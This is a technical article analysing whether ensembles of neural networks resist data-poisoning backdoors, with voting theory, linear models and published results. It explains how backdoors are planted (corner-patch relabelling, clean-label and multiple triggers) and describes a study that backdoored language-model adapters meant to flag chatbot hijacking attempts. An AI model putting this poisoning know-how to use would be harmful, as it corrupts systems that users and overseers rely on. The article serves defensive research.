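# Deep ensembles and fast geometric ensembles as defences against data poisoning

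## What are deep ensembles, fast geometric ensembles and poisoning attacks?

An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained neural networks, called *members*, into one answer. Ensembles usually make fewer mistakes than their members do alone, because the members tend to make mistakes on different inputs. In a *data poisoning* attack, someone changes or adds training examples so that the trained network behaves as the attacker wants. If an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour in one member, the others may outvote it if they have not learned the same behaviour, which depends largely on what data each member was trained on.

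### How training works, and what the seed changes

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class it knows. The class with the highest probability is its label. The output depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network small batches of labelled images, measures how far the predictions lie from the labels, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that shrinks the gap. The *learning rate* sets the size of each shift, and one pass through all the training images is an *epoch*. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

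Σᵢ L( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ its label, f_θ the network, and L the loss, which measures the gap between prediction and label.

The *seed* is the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images. Training with a new seed ends at different weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, observe that networks with different final weights often have very similar error rates but make different mistakes. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the same architecture twice on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The two networks had a *disagreement rate* of 19.97%, meaning that they gave different labels to that share of the test images.

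However, the sum above contains the images and labels but not the seed. If a pattern in the images predicts a label, learning it lowers the loss from any starting point, whether the pattern is the shape of a cat's ears or something an attacker added.

### Three ways to build an ensemble

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks that start from different random seeds, usually train on the same data, and have their predicted probabilities averaged. This averaging is called a *soft vote*, while a *hard vote* counts only each member's top label. The usual method comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They recommend five equally weighted members. They also considered training each member on its own random resample of the data, which is standard with other kinds of model, but a resample holds only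 about 63% of the distinct examples, and the results got worse in their experiments. Every member therefore trains on the full dataset, which is sensible for accuracy but exposes every member to every poisoned example.

A *snapshot ensemble* gets its members from a single training run. Huang and colleagues divide the run into a few long cycles, of 40 or 50 epochs each in their CIFAR experiments. Within each cycle, the learning rate falls from high to almost zero and the network converges. They save a copy, then start the next cycle by abruptly raising the rate, which moves the weights away from that solution. The ensemble averages the saved copies' predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-100, this cut the error of a large network from 19.25% to 17.41% for the same amount of training.

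A *fast geometric ensemble* (FGE) also comes from one run, but it takes much smaller steps. Garipov and colleagues based it on the finding, now known as *mode connectivity*, that a path with a single bend can join two trained networks' weights with low loss all the way along. On a straight line between the same weights, the error can reach 90% for one common architecture on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. A short walk along a low-loss path already yields a network with usefully different predictions. FGE therefore trains one network normally for about 80% of the budget, then raises and lowers the learning rate in short cycles and saves a member each time the rate is at its lowest. The members are more alike than separately trained networks. Two of them disagreed on 14.57% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with the 19.97% above.

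All three methods trade accuracy against compute. A deep ensemble of five members takes five training runs, while a snapshot ensemble or an FGE takes about one. On CIFAR-100, with the compute of one training run for each method, Garipov and colleagues measured an error of 27.4% for a single VGG-16 network, 26.4% for a snapshot ensemble and 25.7% for FGE. These two ensembles reduce only the training compute. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that for snapshot ensembles, memory and the time per prediction still grow in proportion to the number of members.

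Deep ensembles were designed mainly to estimate uncertainty, so that confidence drops on unfamiliar input. This was tested by training networks on handwritten digits and then giving them letters. Deep ensembles also improved accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset made up of photographs, the error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five. None of the three methods began as a defence against poisoned data, and their original experiments do not test them as one.

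### A backdoor in 500 images

Suppose an attacker can alter 1% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, each of which is 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker picks 500 images at random from those not labelled "airplane", paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". Someone else then trains a network on the whole set in the ordinary way.

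The resulting network labels a photograph of a dog as a dog, but labels the same photograph "airplane" when the white square is added. This learned behaviour is called a *backdoor*, the square is its *trigger*, and the share of training examples that were altered (here 1%) is the *poison rate*. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the same square, corner and relabelling at poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%.

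In the 500 altered images, only the square predicts the label given in the training set, while the rest of the picture points to a different label. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the network comes to rely on the trigger because it is easy to learn and nothing else accounts for those labels. The square is an extreme case of a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situation the network was meant for.

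The attack goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used handwritten digits and traffic signs rather than CIFAR-10. For the digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to trigger the attack. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the triggered images. For the traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified more than 90% of the stop signs carrying it as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues assumed a strong attacker who runs the training and may change its settings. Later attacks reviewed by Goldblum and colleagues required access only to the data and used far fewer poisoned examples.

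That survey also notes, importantly for ensembles, that attackers want a basic backdoor to be *model-agnostic*, so that the same poisoned data works on any network trained on it. An attacker who only supplies data cannot know the victim's architecture, let alone the seed.

The corner patch is old but still in use, for example in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026). There, every backdoored network is paired with a clean one that has the same architecture, seed and training settings and differs only in its training data. A deep ensemble instead consists of networks trained on the same data with different seeds.

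### Why an accuracy test misses it

Two numbers describe a backdoored network. *Clean accuracy* is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of test inputs with the trigger that it gives the attacker's chosen label. To measure attack success rate for the corner patch, a tester needs an extra test set of images from the other nine classes with the square added, which only someone who knows the trigger can make.

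A normal test set contains no white squares in the corner, so the backdoor stays dormant while the tester measures accuracy. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, gives 93.65% clean accuracy for a standard network on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) covers the same architecture after a BadNets attack at a 10% poison rate: clean accuracy was 91.32% and attack success 95.03%. Somebody who held both networks side by side might notice the missing two points. Somebody who has only the poisoned one sees a classifier that is right nine times in ten. And this is at ten times the poison rate of the example above. (Not every attack is so discreet. In the same experiments one called SIG, which lays a faint wave pattern over the image, left clean accuracy at 84.48%.)

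There is some theory behind the small loss. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solved a miniature case exactly: one artificial neuron and two classes of bell-curve data. Write S for the distance from each class's centre to the decision boundary, in units of the noise, and Φ for the normal distribution function. Without poison the neuron is right with probability Φ(S). If the attacker poisons a small share π of one class, the boundary moves away from one class and towards the other by some amount δ, proportional to π. Average accuracy becomes

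½ [ Φ(S + δ) + Φ(S − δ) ] ≈ Φ(S) + ½ Φ″(S) δ²

The gain on one class cancels the loss on the other, except for a remainder proportional to π², where π is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. At 1% poison, the remainder is 0.0001 times a constant that depends on the trigger.

In the same model, an attacker who uses less poison to avoid detection needs a stronger trigger. If the attacker uses a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times stronger to work on a neuron with fixed features, but only about three times stronger on one that learns its features from the data, as modern networks do.

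Attack success is less dependable than these figures may suggest. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and on flower photographs with several triggers. The success rate varied widely with architecture and trigger, while the choice of trigger had very little effect on accuracy. Their "poison-rate" is the share of the target class that the attacker replaces, so their usual setting of 10% is roughly 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. *BackdoorBench* also compared several ways of choosing which images to poison and found clear differences at a 1% poison rate, but mostly similar results at 10%.

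*BackdoorBench* also reports *robust accuracy*, the share of triggered inputs that get their true label, because a prediction can differ from the attacker's label and still be wrong. If an ensemble labels the triggered dog image "frog" instead of the attacker's "airplane", attack success falls but robust accuracy does not rise.

### Other attacks that go by similar names

Anyone who looked through the 500 altered images would see dogs and ships labelled "airplane". *Clean-label poisons* avoid this because each poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a person. One method that Goldblum and colleagues describe takes real images of the target class, distorts them slightly to make their normal features harder to learn, and then adds the trigger. This is still a backdoor, since "clean-label" describes only how the poison looks.

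Another family of attacks uses no trigger, so the attacker changes nothing at test time. The attacker chooses one test image in advance, such as a particular photograph of a truck, and alters training images so that the trained network misclassifies it. In a *feature collision*, the attacker takes images from the class they want the network to assign to the truck, and slightly alters them until a network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the truck. To a person, the altered images still look like their own class. The success rate is how often the chosen image receives the wanted label over repeated attacks, so it is not directly comparable with the success rate of a patch.

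*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the great majority test only against obvious attacks, which use wrong labels and mostly simple visible patches. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

*Adversarial examples* are a different matter, although people often quote evidence about them in discussions of poisoning. Here the training data are clean. The attacker takes a finished network and looks for a small change to a test input that makes it fail. A simple version computes

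x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L )

which shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in an honest network, whereas a backdoor is something the attacker put in.

Adversarial examples are easy to confuse with poisoning in work on ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues include adversarial training as an optional step, and Garipov and colleagues suggest as future work that a system could resist adversarial attacks by answering each query with a different network from a low-loss path. Both ideas concern changes to test inputs. To fool an ensemble with an adversarial example, the attacker must find one change that works on several networks, none of which learned to respond to it. With a patch backdoor, every member may already have learned to respond to the patch during training. An ensemble's resistance to adversarial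 examples therefore seems to be weak evidence that it resists backdoors, though this is an inference from how the attacks work, not a measurement.

### Which members does the poison reach?

In most deep ensembles, and in snapshot ensembles and FGE as normally built, all members train on the same data, so an attacker has to poison the data only once. Each of the five members of a deep ensemble would train on all 500 altered images, but with different initial weights and in a different order. Members of an FGE also share most of a training run.

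A defender can instead train each member on a different part of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a hard vote among the members. A single altered image then reaches only one member, but each member also learns from fewer examples.

The members of an ensemble can also come from different suppliers. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends an architecture to an outside trainer, or downloads a finished network from a public repository, and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. A backdoored network can pass that check, so the user might obtain several networks from different suppliers and combine their predictions by voting. Poison in one supplier's data then affects only that supplier's network, unless the others collected the same images from the web or built on the same pre-trained model.

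## When can a vote or an average overrule a backdoor?

Whether the poison reaches one member or all of them, the ensemble has to turn several answers into one. Write M for the number of members, fₘ(x) for the label that member m gives to an input x, and Pₘ(c | x) for the probability it gives to class c. The two voting rules are then

hard vote: the class c with the largest Σₘ 1[ fₘ(x) = c ]

soft vote: the class c with the largest (1/M) Σₘ Pₘ(c | x)

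where 1[…] is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (2024) defines both rules in this way. Below, a member *follows the trigger* on an image if it gives the attacker's label once the trigger is there.

### Five independent members

Suppose each member follows the trigger with probability p, independently of the others, and M is odd. The chance that a majority follows is

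B(M, p) = Σₖ C(M, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (M + 1)/2 to M

Here k is the number of members that follow the backdoor, and C(M, k) counts the ways to choose them. For five members and p = 0.3, the terms for three, four and five followers are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, so the attack succeeds about 16% of the time instead of 30%. At p = 0.5 the vote makes no difference. Above that, voting among independent members makes the attack more likely to succeed, raising its success rate to about 99% at p = 0.9.

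This is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, working for the attacker. Condorcet considered jurors who each reach the right verdict independently, with the same probability above one half, and showed that a larger jury has a more reliable majority. Nothing in the mathematics depends on the verdict being right. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) gives a modern proof that adds two members at a time. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the existing vote has a margin of one. For a backdoor, going from n = 2m + 1 members to n + 2 changes attack success by

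C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ · (2p − 1)

Only the last factor can be negative, so each extra pair of members lowers attack success when p is below 0.5 and raises it when p is above 0.5. The decline can be slow. At p = 0.45, attack success is 41% with five members and 31% with 25.

An ensemble with an even number of members can tie, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996), which introduced voting among models trained on random resamples of the data, gave ties to the class with the lowest number. In CIFAR-10 that class is "airplane", the attacker's label in the corner-patch example, so an ensemble of four with this rule would output the attacker's label in every two-two split between "airplane" and another class.

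With ten classes, the attacker may not need a majority. If five members label a triggered dog image "airplane", "airplane", "dog", "cat" and "deer", then "airplane" wins with two votes. *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020) treats this *plurality* rule and majority voting as separate methods, but papers do not use these names consistently. *When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses "majority vote" for a formula that picks the most common label.

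Suppose each of five members independently follows the trigger with probability p = 0.3. If the members that ignore the trigger never agree with one another, two votes are enough for the attack, and it succeeds 47% of the time. If they always agree, it succeeds 16% of the time. A small patch leaves the dog visible, so most of them should agree on "dog" and the true rate should be nearer 16%, though this is an inference. A defender can also require more than half the votes and return no label otherwise, but then some ordinary images will also get no label.

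### Members that share their data are not independent

The binomial formula assumes that every triggered image is equally likely to fool a member and that members err independently. Members of a deep ensemble train separately, so none influences another, but their answers can still be correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people's votes correlate if they all rely on the same evidence, even when a secret ballot stops them from influencing each other. Every member of a deep ensemble has seen the same 500 altered images, so the members will tend to be wrong together.

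The triggered images differ too. A white square in the corner stands out in a night scene but hardly shows against snow. We therefore define q(x) for each triggered input x as the chance that a newly trained member follows the trigger on x, with the poisoned training set fixed and only the seed varying. Breiman analysed voting in a similar way, using the frequency with which a newly trained predictor gives each class to a fixed input, but he varied the training sample instead of the seed.

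Once x is fixed, the members of a deep ensemble are independent draws, which is also how Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, treat them. The binomial formula therefore still holds for one image at a time:

attack success of one network = average over x of q(x)

attack success of M members = average over x of B(M, q(x))

(Even this weaker independence is doubtful for members of a snapshot ensemble or an FGE, because they come from a single training run.) As M grows, B(M, q) goes to 0 where q is below one half and to 1 where q is above it. An ensemble's attack success therefore approaches the share of triggered inputs where q(x) is above one half, plus half the share where it equals one half.

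The table applies these formulas to three invented backdoors in a two-class problem. Each succeeds on 30% of triggered inputs against a single network.

| Values of q(x) | One network | 5 members | 25 members | Limit for many members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every input | 30% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 on 30% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 on half the inputs, 0 on the rest | 30% | 34% | 42% | 50% |

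If q is 0.3 on every input, the seed determines which members follow the trigger on a given image, and the other members outvote them. If q is 1 on 30% of the inputs, all members follow the trigger on the same images, so voting cannot help. Testing a single network cannot distinguish these two backdoors. In the last row, attack success on a single network is well below one half, but voting raises it because the successes are concentrated on images where most members follow the trigger.

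In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) define an ensemble's *polarization* as the share of inputs on which more than half the members are wrong, divided by the average of the squared share of wrong members. If we replace "is wrong" with "follows the trigger", the three rows in the table have polarizations of 0, 1 and about 2.8. Kim and colleagues found values around 4/3 for ordinary mistakes across a range of architectures on CIFAR-10, and they conjecture that independently trained networks which fit their training data perfectly stay below 4/3. If that limit also held for triggered images, it would rule out a backdoor like the one in the last row, but this is a guess because their test images had no triggers.

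### How much a vote can change

A hard vote makes at most twice as many errors as its members do on average, whether or not their errors are independent. Theisen and colleagues set out this known result and construct ensembles that reach the limit. The limit holds because the vote can be wrong on an input only if at least half the members are wrong there. If the members are wrong on a share e of inputs on average, at most a share 2e of inputs can have that many wrong members.

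The same reasoning limits how often a hard vote can resist a trigger. The BadNets attack from the previous section succeeded on 95.03% of triggered images. If the members of an ensemble averaged that rate, they would resist the trigger on an average of about 5% of the images, and at least half of them could resist it together on at most 10%. A hard vote would therefore leave attack success at 90% or more, regardless of how many members the ensemble had or how much their weights differed.

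Theisen and colleagues also prove that voting does no harm if the ensemble is *competent*. Roughly, this means that inputs on which a minority of members are wrong must be at least as common as inputs on which a similarly sized majority are wrong. They found that this condition held for five-member deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 and on several versions of it with corruptions such as blur or noise. A strong backdoor breaks the condition on triggered images, where nearly all members are wrong nearly all the time, so the guarantee no longer applies to those images.

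Mattei and Garreau show the same split in a medical task with clean data. They trained a small network to tell melanomas from benign growths, and built an ensemble by running it many times with random parts switched off. As they added members, accuracy over the whole test set had no clear trend, but it rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the others. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that this happens for independent members once the ensemble is large enough. Triggered images with q(x) above one half would belong to the group that gets worse.

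### When averaging loses and counting holds

Soft voting can also fail when most members are right, because a confident member moves the average more than an uncertain one. Suppose three members classify a triggered image in a two-class problem and give the attacker's class probabilities of 0.99, 0.40 and 0.40. Two of the three choose the correct label, so a hard vote is correct. The average is about 0.60, so a soft vote chooses the attacker's label.

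A single backdoored member can win the average only if the other members are unsure. If one member of three is certain of the attacker's class, the other two must each give that class more than 0.25 for it to win. In an ensemble of five, the other four must each give it more than 0.375. Members that never learned the backdoor would normally give it far less on a clear photograph of a dog. The attack is more likely to succeed when the image is blurred or ambiguous, or when other members have partly learned the trigger.

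A soft vote can also correctly classify an image that a hard vote gets wrong. If three members give the attacker's class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the hard vote follows the trigger, but the average is 0.38, so the soft vote is right. Which rule is safer depends on whether the members that follow the trigger are more confident than the ones that resist it. Researchers have compared the two rules on seven backdoored networks, a case that belongs with ensembles from several suppliers.

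A soft vote can also look better than it is if the tester measures the loss instead of the predicted labels. Mattei and Garreau prove that the expected cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, never rises as independent members join the average, even on images that the ensemble continues to get wrong. The loss on triggered images could therefore fall with every added member while the attack succeeded more often.

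### What to measure

The backdoors in the table differ in how often members disagree on triggered inputs. In a two-class problem, two members disagree on input x with probability 2q(x)(1 − q(x)). Averaged over the inputs, the disagreement rate is 42% for the backdoor with q = 0.3 everywhere, 0% for the one that works on the same 30% of images in every network, and 24% for the one that voting makes worse.

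Disagreement also caps what a hard vote can achieve. Theisen and colleagues prove that voting lowers the error rate by at most the average disagreement rate between members, measured on the same inputs. Their proof goes through unchanged if "gives the attacker's label" replaces "makes an error" (an inference from the proof, which they wrote for ordinary mistakes):

attack success of the ensemble ≥ average attack success of its members − disagreement rate on triggered inputs

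If pairs of members give different labels to 2% of triggered images, a hard vote can lower the attack's success rate by at most two percentage points.

High disagreement does not guarantee any improvement, as the 24% case shows. Kim and colleagues give a simpler example, in which three quarters of the classifiers always return one label and the rest always return another. The disagreement is the same whichever label is correct, but the vote is right only when the majority's label is correct. So a tester also needs the members' average attack success. Recording how many members give the attacker's label for each triggered image helps too, since success can vary widely between networks. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) reports that one feature-collision attack succeeded 93% of the time when the attacker knew the network and 17% when the attacker did not.

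Five members give only a rough estimate of q(x). Three followers out of five occur 35% of the time when q(x) is 0.6 and 23% of the time when it is 0.4, but a larger ensemble would reach opposite decisions on those two images. Measured attack success also depends on the choice of test images. *DeBackdoor* (2025) notes that only some papers leave out images that already belong to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10 those are a tenth of the test set, and a clean ensemble labels nearly all of them "airplane", so including them gives an attack success rate of about 10% even without a backdoor.

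The rate at which networks disagree on clean images puts no limit on how often they disagree on triggered ones, because it is an average over different inputs. Most work on ensembles reports the clean rate, which is much easier to measure. Garipov and colleagues' pair of CIFAR-100 networks disagreed on a fifth of clean images. Two networks that had both learned the same corner patch perfectly could disagree that often on clean images and still agree on every triggered one.

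## Do separately trained networks learn the same backdoor from the same data?

Usually they do, if the trigger is strong and the attacker has poisoned enough examples. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. For three of them, they retrained the network with four more seeds at a 5% poison rate, and the attack success rate changed by less than half a percentage point. The three were BadNets, which adds a patch to the image; Blend, which mixes a fixed pattern into the whole image; and BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours throughout.

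An attack with the same success rate on two networks can still succeed on different images in each, but those images can differ very little when the rate is near 100%. On CIFAR-10 at the 5% poisoning rate, BadNets succeeded on 100% of triggered images, and Blend and BppAttack each succeeded on 99.8%. If the success rate on each of five networks were half a point below 99.8%, the attack would fail on 0.7% of images per network. A hard vote could at most double that share, so the attack would still succeed at least 98.6% of the time.

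That figure is an inference from the voting bound in the previous section. No one appears to have published the attack success rate of a deep ensemble whose members all trained on the same poisoned data, although anyone who has already trained five such networks could measure it by counting their votes. Other results on individual networks also support the inference. For example, the two backdoored networks of Zhao and colleagues missed the attacker's target on only 0.07% and 2% of triggered images.

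### Why a new seed leaves the trigger in place

The corner patch is easy to learn from any random seed, and it is the only feature that explains the poisoned labels. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that nothing fundamental separates a trigger from a dataset's natural features, so searching for poisoned examples amounts to searching for strong features. If that is right, networks with different seeds should all learn the trigger for the same reason that they all learn to use wheels to recognise cars.

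Attacks work better when the trigger predicts the label whatever else is in the picture. In 2020, Truong and colleagues compared taking all the poisoned images from a single class with spreading the same number over every class except the target. With a wave pattern as the trigger on CIFAR-10, spreading them raised average attack success from 58% to 97% on one architecture, from 27% to 73% on another and from 40% to 85% on the third. They suggest that a network learns the trigger better when images from many classes carry it and all have the same label.

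Networks also tend to learn triggers early. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, recorded the training loss on poisoned and clean images separately for nine attacks. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images in the first few epochs. It fell faster still at higher poison rates. In six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. By then the network has seen each image only twice, so the order of the images has had little chance to matter.

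This pattern has exceptions. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that networks learn some poisoned images more slowly than clean ones. Images from Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a specially computed trigger, had a higher loss than clean images until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. A blended noise pattern was easier to learn than clean images at high poison rates and harder at low ones. *BackdoorBench* reports a similar result for a defence that picks out the 500 training images with the lowest early loss. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 were poisoned at a 10% poison rate, but none were at 5%.

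Slow learning does not protect the ensemble, because members vote after training has finished, whether they learned the trigger in epoch 2 or epoch 20. In the tests by Alex and colleagues, Narcissus succeeded 76% of the time with only 25 poisoned images, and the noise pattern succeeded on more than 99.9% of triggered images at a 1% poison rate (with the pattern at double strength during testing).

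### The trigger in ridge regression

A small example shows how a backdoor can be entirely independent of the seed. Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Suppose the attacker adds n poisoned examples whose ordinary features give a score of 0, but whose label is 1. A gap of 1 then remains for the model to fit. The trigger has strength a and lies along a direction that the clean data do not use, so only the poisoned examples affect the weight w in that direction. With a penalty of L, training chooses the w that minimises

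n(1 − aw)² + Lw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = na / (na² + L). Adding the trigger to a new input therefore raises its score by

aw = na² / (na² + L)

For a = 1, L = 5 and n = 50, this is 50/55, or 0.91. The result doesn't depend on the random seed, because the training objective has a single minimum and every training run that converges ends there, whatever its starting weights or the order of its examples. In an ensemble of a hundred such models, every model would have the same backdoor, and their average would also be 0.91.

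The formula also shows when the attack is weak. The table keeps L at 5.

| Poisoned examples n | Trigger strength a | Score added by the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

A trigger that is ten times fainter needs a hundred times as many poisoned examples. The same relationship holds for Seddik and Seddik's neuron with fixed features. If the classifier switches to the attacker's label at a score of 0.5, the attack works once na² exceeds L.

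Real networks trained from different seeds end at different weights, so their scores would vary somewhat. A small variation would not change the outcome at a score of 0.91, but near 0.5 it can determine whether the member follows the trigger. Seeds should therefore disagree mostly about backdoors that are only just strong enough to work. This is a guess from a linear model, but it fits the experiments with few poisoned examples described below.

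### From the ridge example to real networks

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, derives a more general version of this formula. It concerns kernel ridge regression, which Granziol uses as a model of very wide neural networks. A kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of how similar two inputs are, and the model's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Suppose m poisoned examples lie close together at a point ζ and have the label y. The score of a triggered input x₀ then changes by

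k(x₀, ζ) · y · m / (c + k(ζ, ζ) · m)

where c is the penalty. Replacing m with n, c with L, y with 1 and both similarities with a² gives the ridge formula above. The derivation assumes that the poisoned examples are nearly identical as far as the kernel is concerned, and that they dominate the change in the score when the trigger is present. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off.

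Granziol also uses the model to predict the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends as the input changes, which a defender might inspect for signs of a backdoor. The predicted curvature grows with the square of the trigger's effect, and for some kernels it stays tiny even when the attack works well. Granziol further predicts that a defender can weaken the backdoor by penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but only by making the model fit its data less well.

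Granziol tested these predictions on a 110-layer network with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly using a small L-shaped trigger. Attack success rose with the poison rate, and the attack could succeed at poison rates too low for the trigger to show up in the curvature. The gradient penalty reduced both attack success and clean accuracy. Longer training undid much of the protection. With a 2% poison rate and a strong penalty, attack success was 7% after 90 epochs and 71% after 450, while clean accuracy rose from 75% to 79%.

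The assumption that poisoned examples are near-copies also held up fairly well. At a 1% poison rate on CIFAR-10, Granziol compared the network's internal representations of images with and without the trigger. Adding the trigger reduced the distance between the averages of the nine other classes and the average of the target class from 5.1–6.2 units to 1.1–1.8 units. Images of different classes, such as dogs and ships, had therefore become similar to each other and to the target class.

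These experiments check the direction of the predictions more than the exact formula. The mathematical model's formula does not include a seed, but the experiments do not test whether the seed matters, because they do not compare seeds or test an ensemble.

### What averaging more and more models converges to

Ridge regression has no randomness to average away, which makes it a slightly unfair test of ensembles. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study a model that does have some, the random-feature regressor:

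h(x) = (1/√D) Σᵢ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x), with i running from 1 to D

Each φ(ωᵢ, x) is a feature of the input, such as the output of one neuron with random weights ωᵢ. The seed determines those weights, and training adjusts only the θᵢ, which set how much each feature counts. The model is *overparameterised*, meaning here that it has more features than training examples, so it can fit every label exactly. Many choices of θ do this, and the analysis uses the one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero. The members of the ensemble share one training set and differ only in their random features.

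Their Theorem 3.2 concerns the average prediction of infinitely many such members. At every input, this average equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features:

k_N(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

K contains the similarities between all pairs of training examples, k_N(x) contains the similarities between x and each training example, and y contains the training labels. The theorem requires that K has an inverse, that extreme feature values are rare enough, and that the features are varied enough to fit any set of labels. It applies when there is no penalty on the weights, but Dern and colleagues also prove that with a small penalty, the two predictions differ by at most a constant times that penalty.

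The labels y can be anything, including labels an attacker has changed. If the infinitely wide model raises the attacker's score when the trigger appears, the infinite ensemble raises it by exactly the same amount. Adding members removes the variation between seeds but leaves the response that the members share. Dern and colleagues do not discuss poisoning, so this application of the theorem is an inference. The ridge example suggests how large the shared response might be. Without a penalty (L = 0), the trigger adds a score of 1 for any number of poisoned examples, because the model can fit them without penalty.

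The theorem may also help explain why small networks might be less consistent. If the random features follow a normal distribution, the variance between members is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where D is the number of features and N is the number of training examples. The variance is therefore large when members have barely more features than examples, and it shrinks as they get wider.

These results are only suggestive for an ensemble of five deep networks. Deep networks change their features during training, and Seddik and Seddik's analysis shows that this can alter how strong a trigger has to be. The theorem averages raw numerical outputs, while a deep ensemble averages probabilities or counts labels. Five members may also be far from the infinite limit. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random-feature models cannot fully explain neural networks. When they tested small neural networks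 on California house prices, ensembles came closer to a single large network as their members grew wider, but less clearly than with random features. The theorem also doesn't cover ensembles whose members a defender deliberately trains to differ from each other.

### One network can learn several backdoors

An attacker can plant several triggers in the same data, and in experiments by Alex and colleagues a single network learned most of them. This makes it unlikely that networks trained from different seeds would each learn a different trigger and so outvote one another. The experiments planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once, altering about 8% of the images in total, and trained one network on the result. Five of the seven attacks succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images. The other two used a single altered pixel, which succeeded on 35%, and faint stripes, which succeeded on 45%.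 Clean accuracy was 91.8%, and planting all the attacks together lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Accuracy fell by a similarly small amount with six backdoors in a traffic-sign dataset and five in Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, five attacks succeeded 89% of the time on average, although together they altered only 0.28% of the images. An attacker who plants several triggers in shared data needs most ensemble members to learn just one of the same triggers, and these results suggest that most members would learn several.

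The attacks affected each other. On the traffic signs, the single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time on its own and 93% of the time alongside the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the same kind of trigger fell from 67% to 35% when the other attacks were added. A trigger that seems harmless when tested alone may therefore be effective in data that several people have poisoned.

### Where the networks can differ

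The clearest differences between seeds come from attacks with barely enough poison to work. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied language models instead of image classifiers. Lelle trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise an existing model, to sort prompts into harmless ones and attempts to hijack a chatbot. The training set combined 546 clean examples with a varying number of poisoned ones, which were hijacking attempts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "harmless". For each number of poisoned examples, Lelle trained three adapters with different seeds.

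| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 18 | 46% | 14 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

With 25 poisoned examples, attack success reached 100%. Results vary most between seeds in the middle of the range, as expected from the ridge example. However, Lelle's seed also determined which examples were poisoned, so the differences in the table are probably larger than those between members of a deep ensemble would be.

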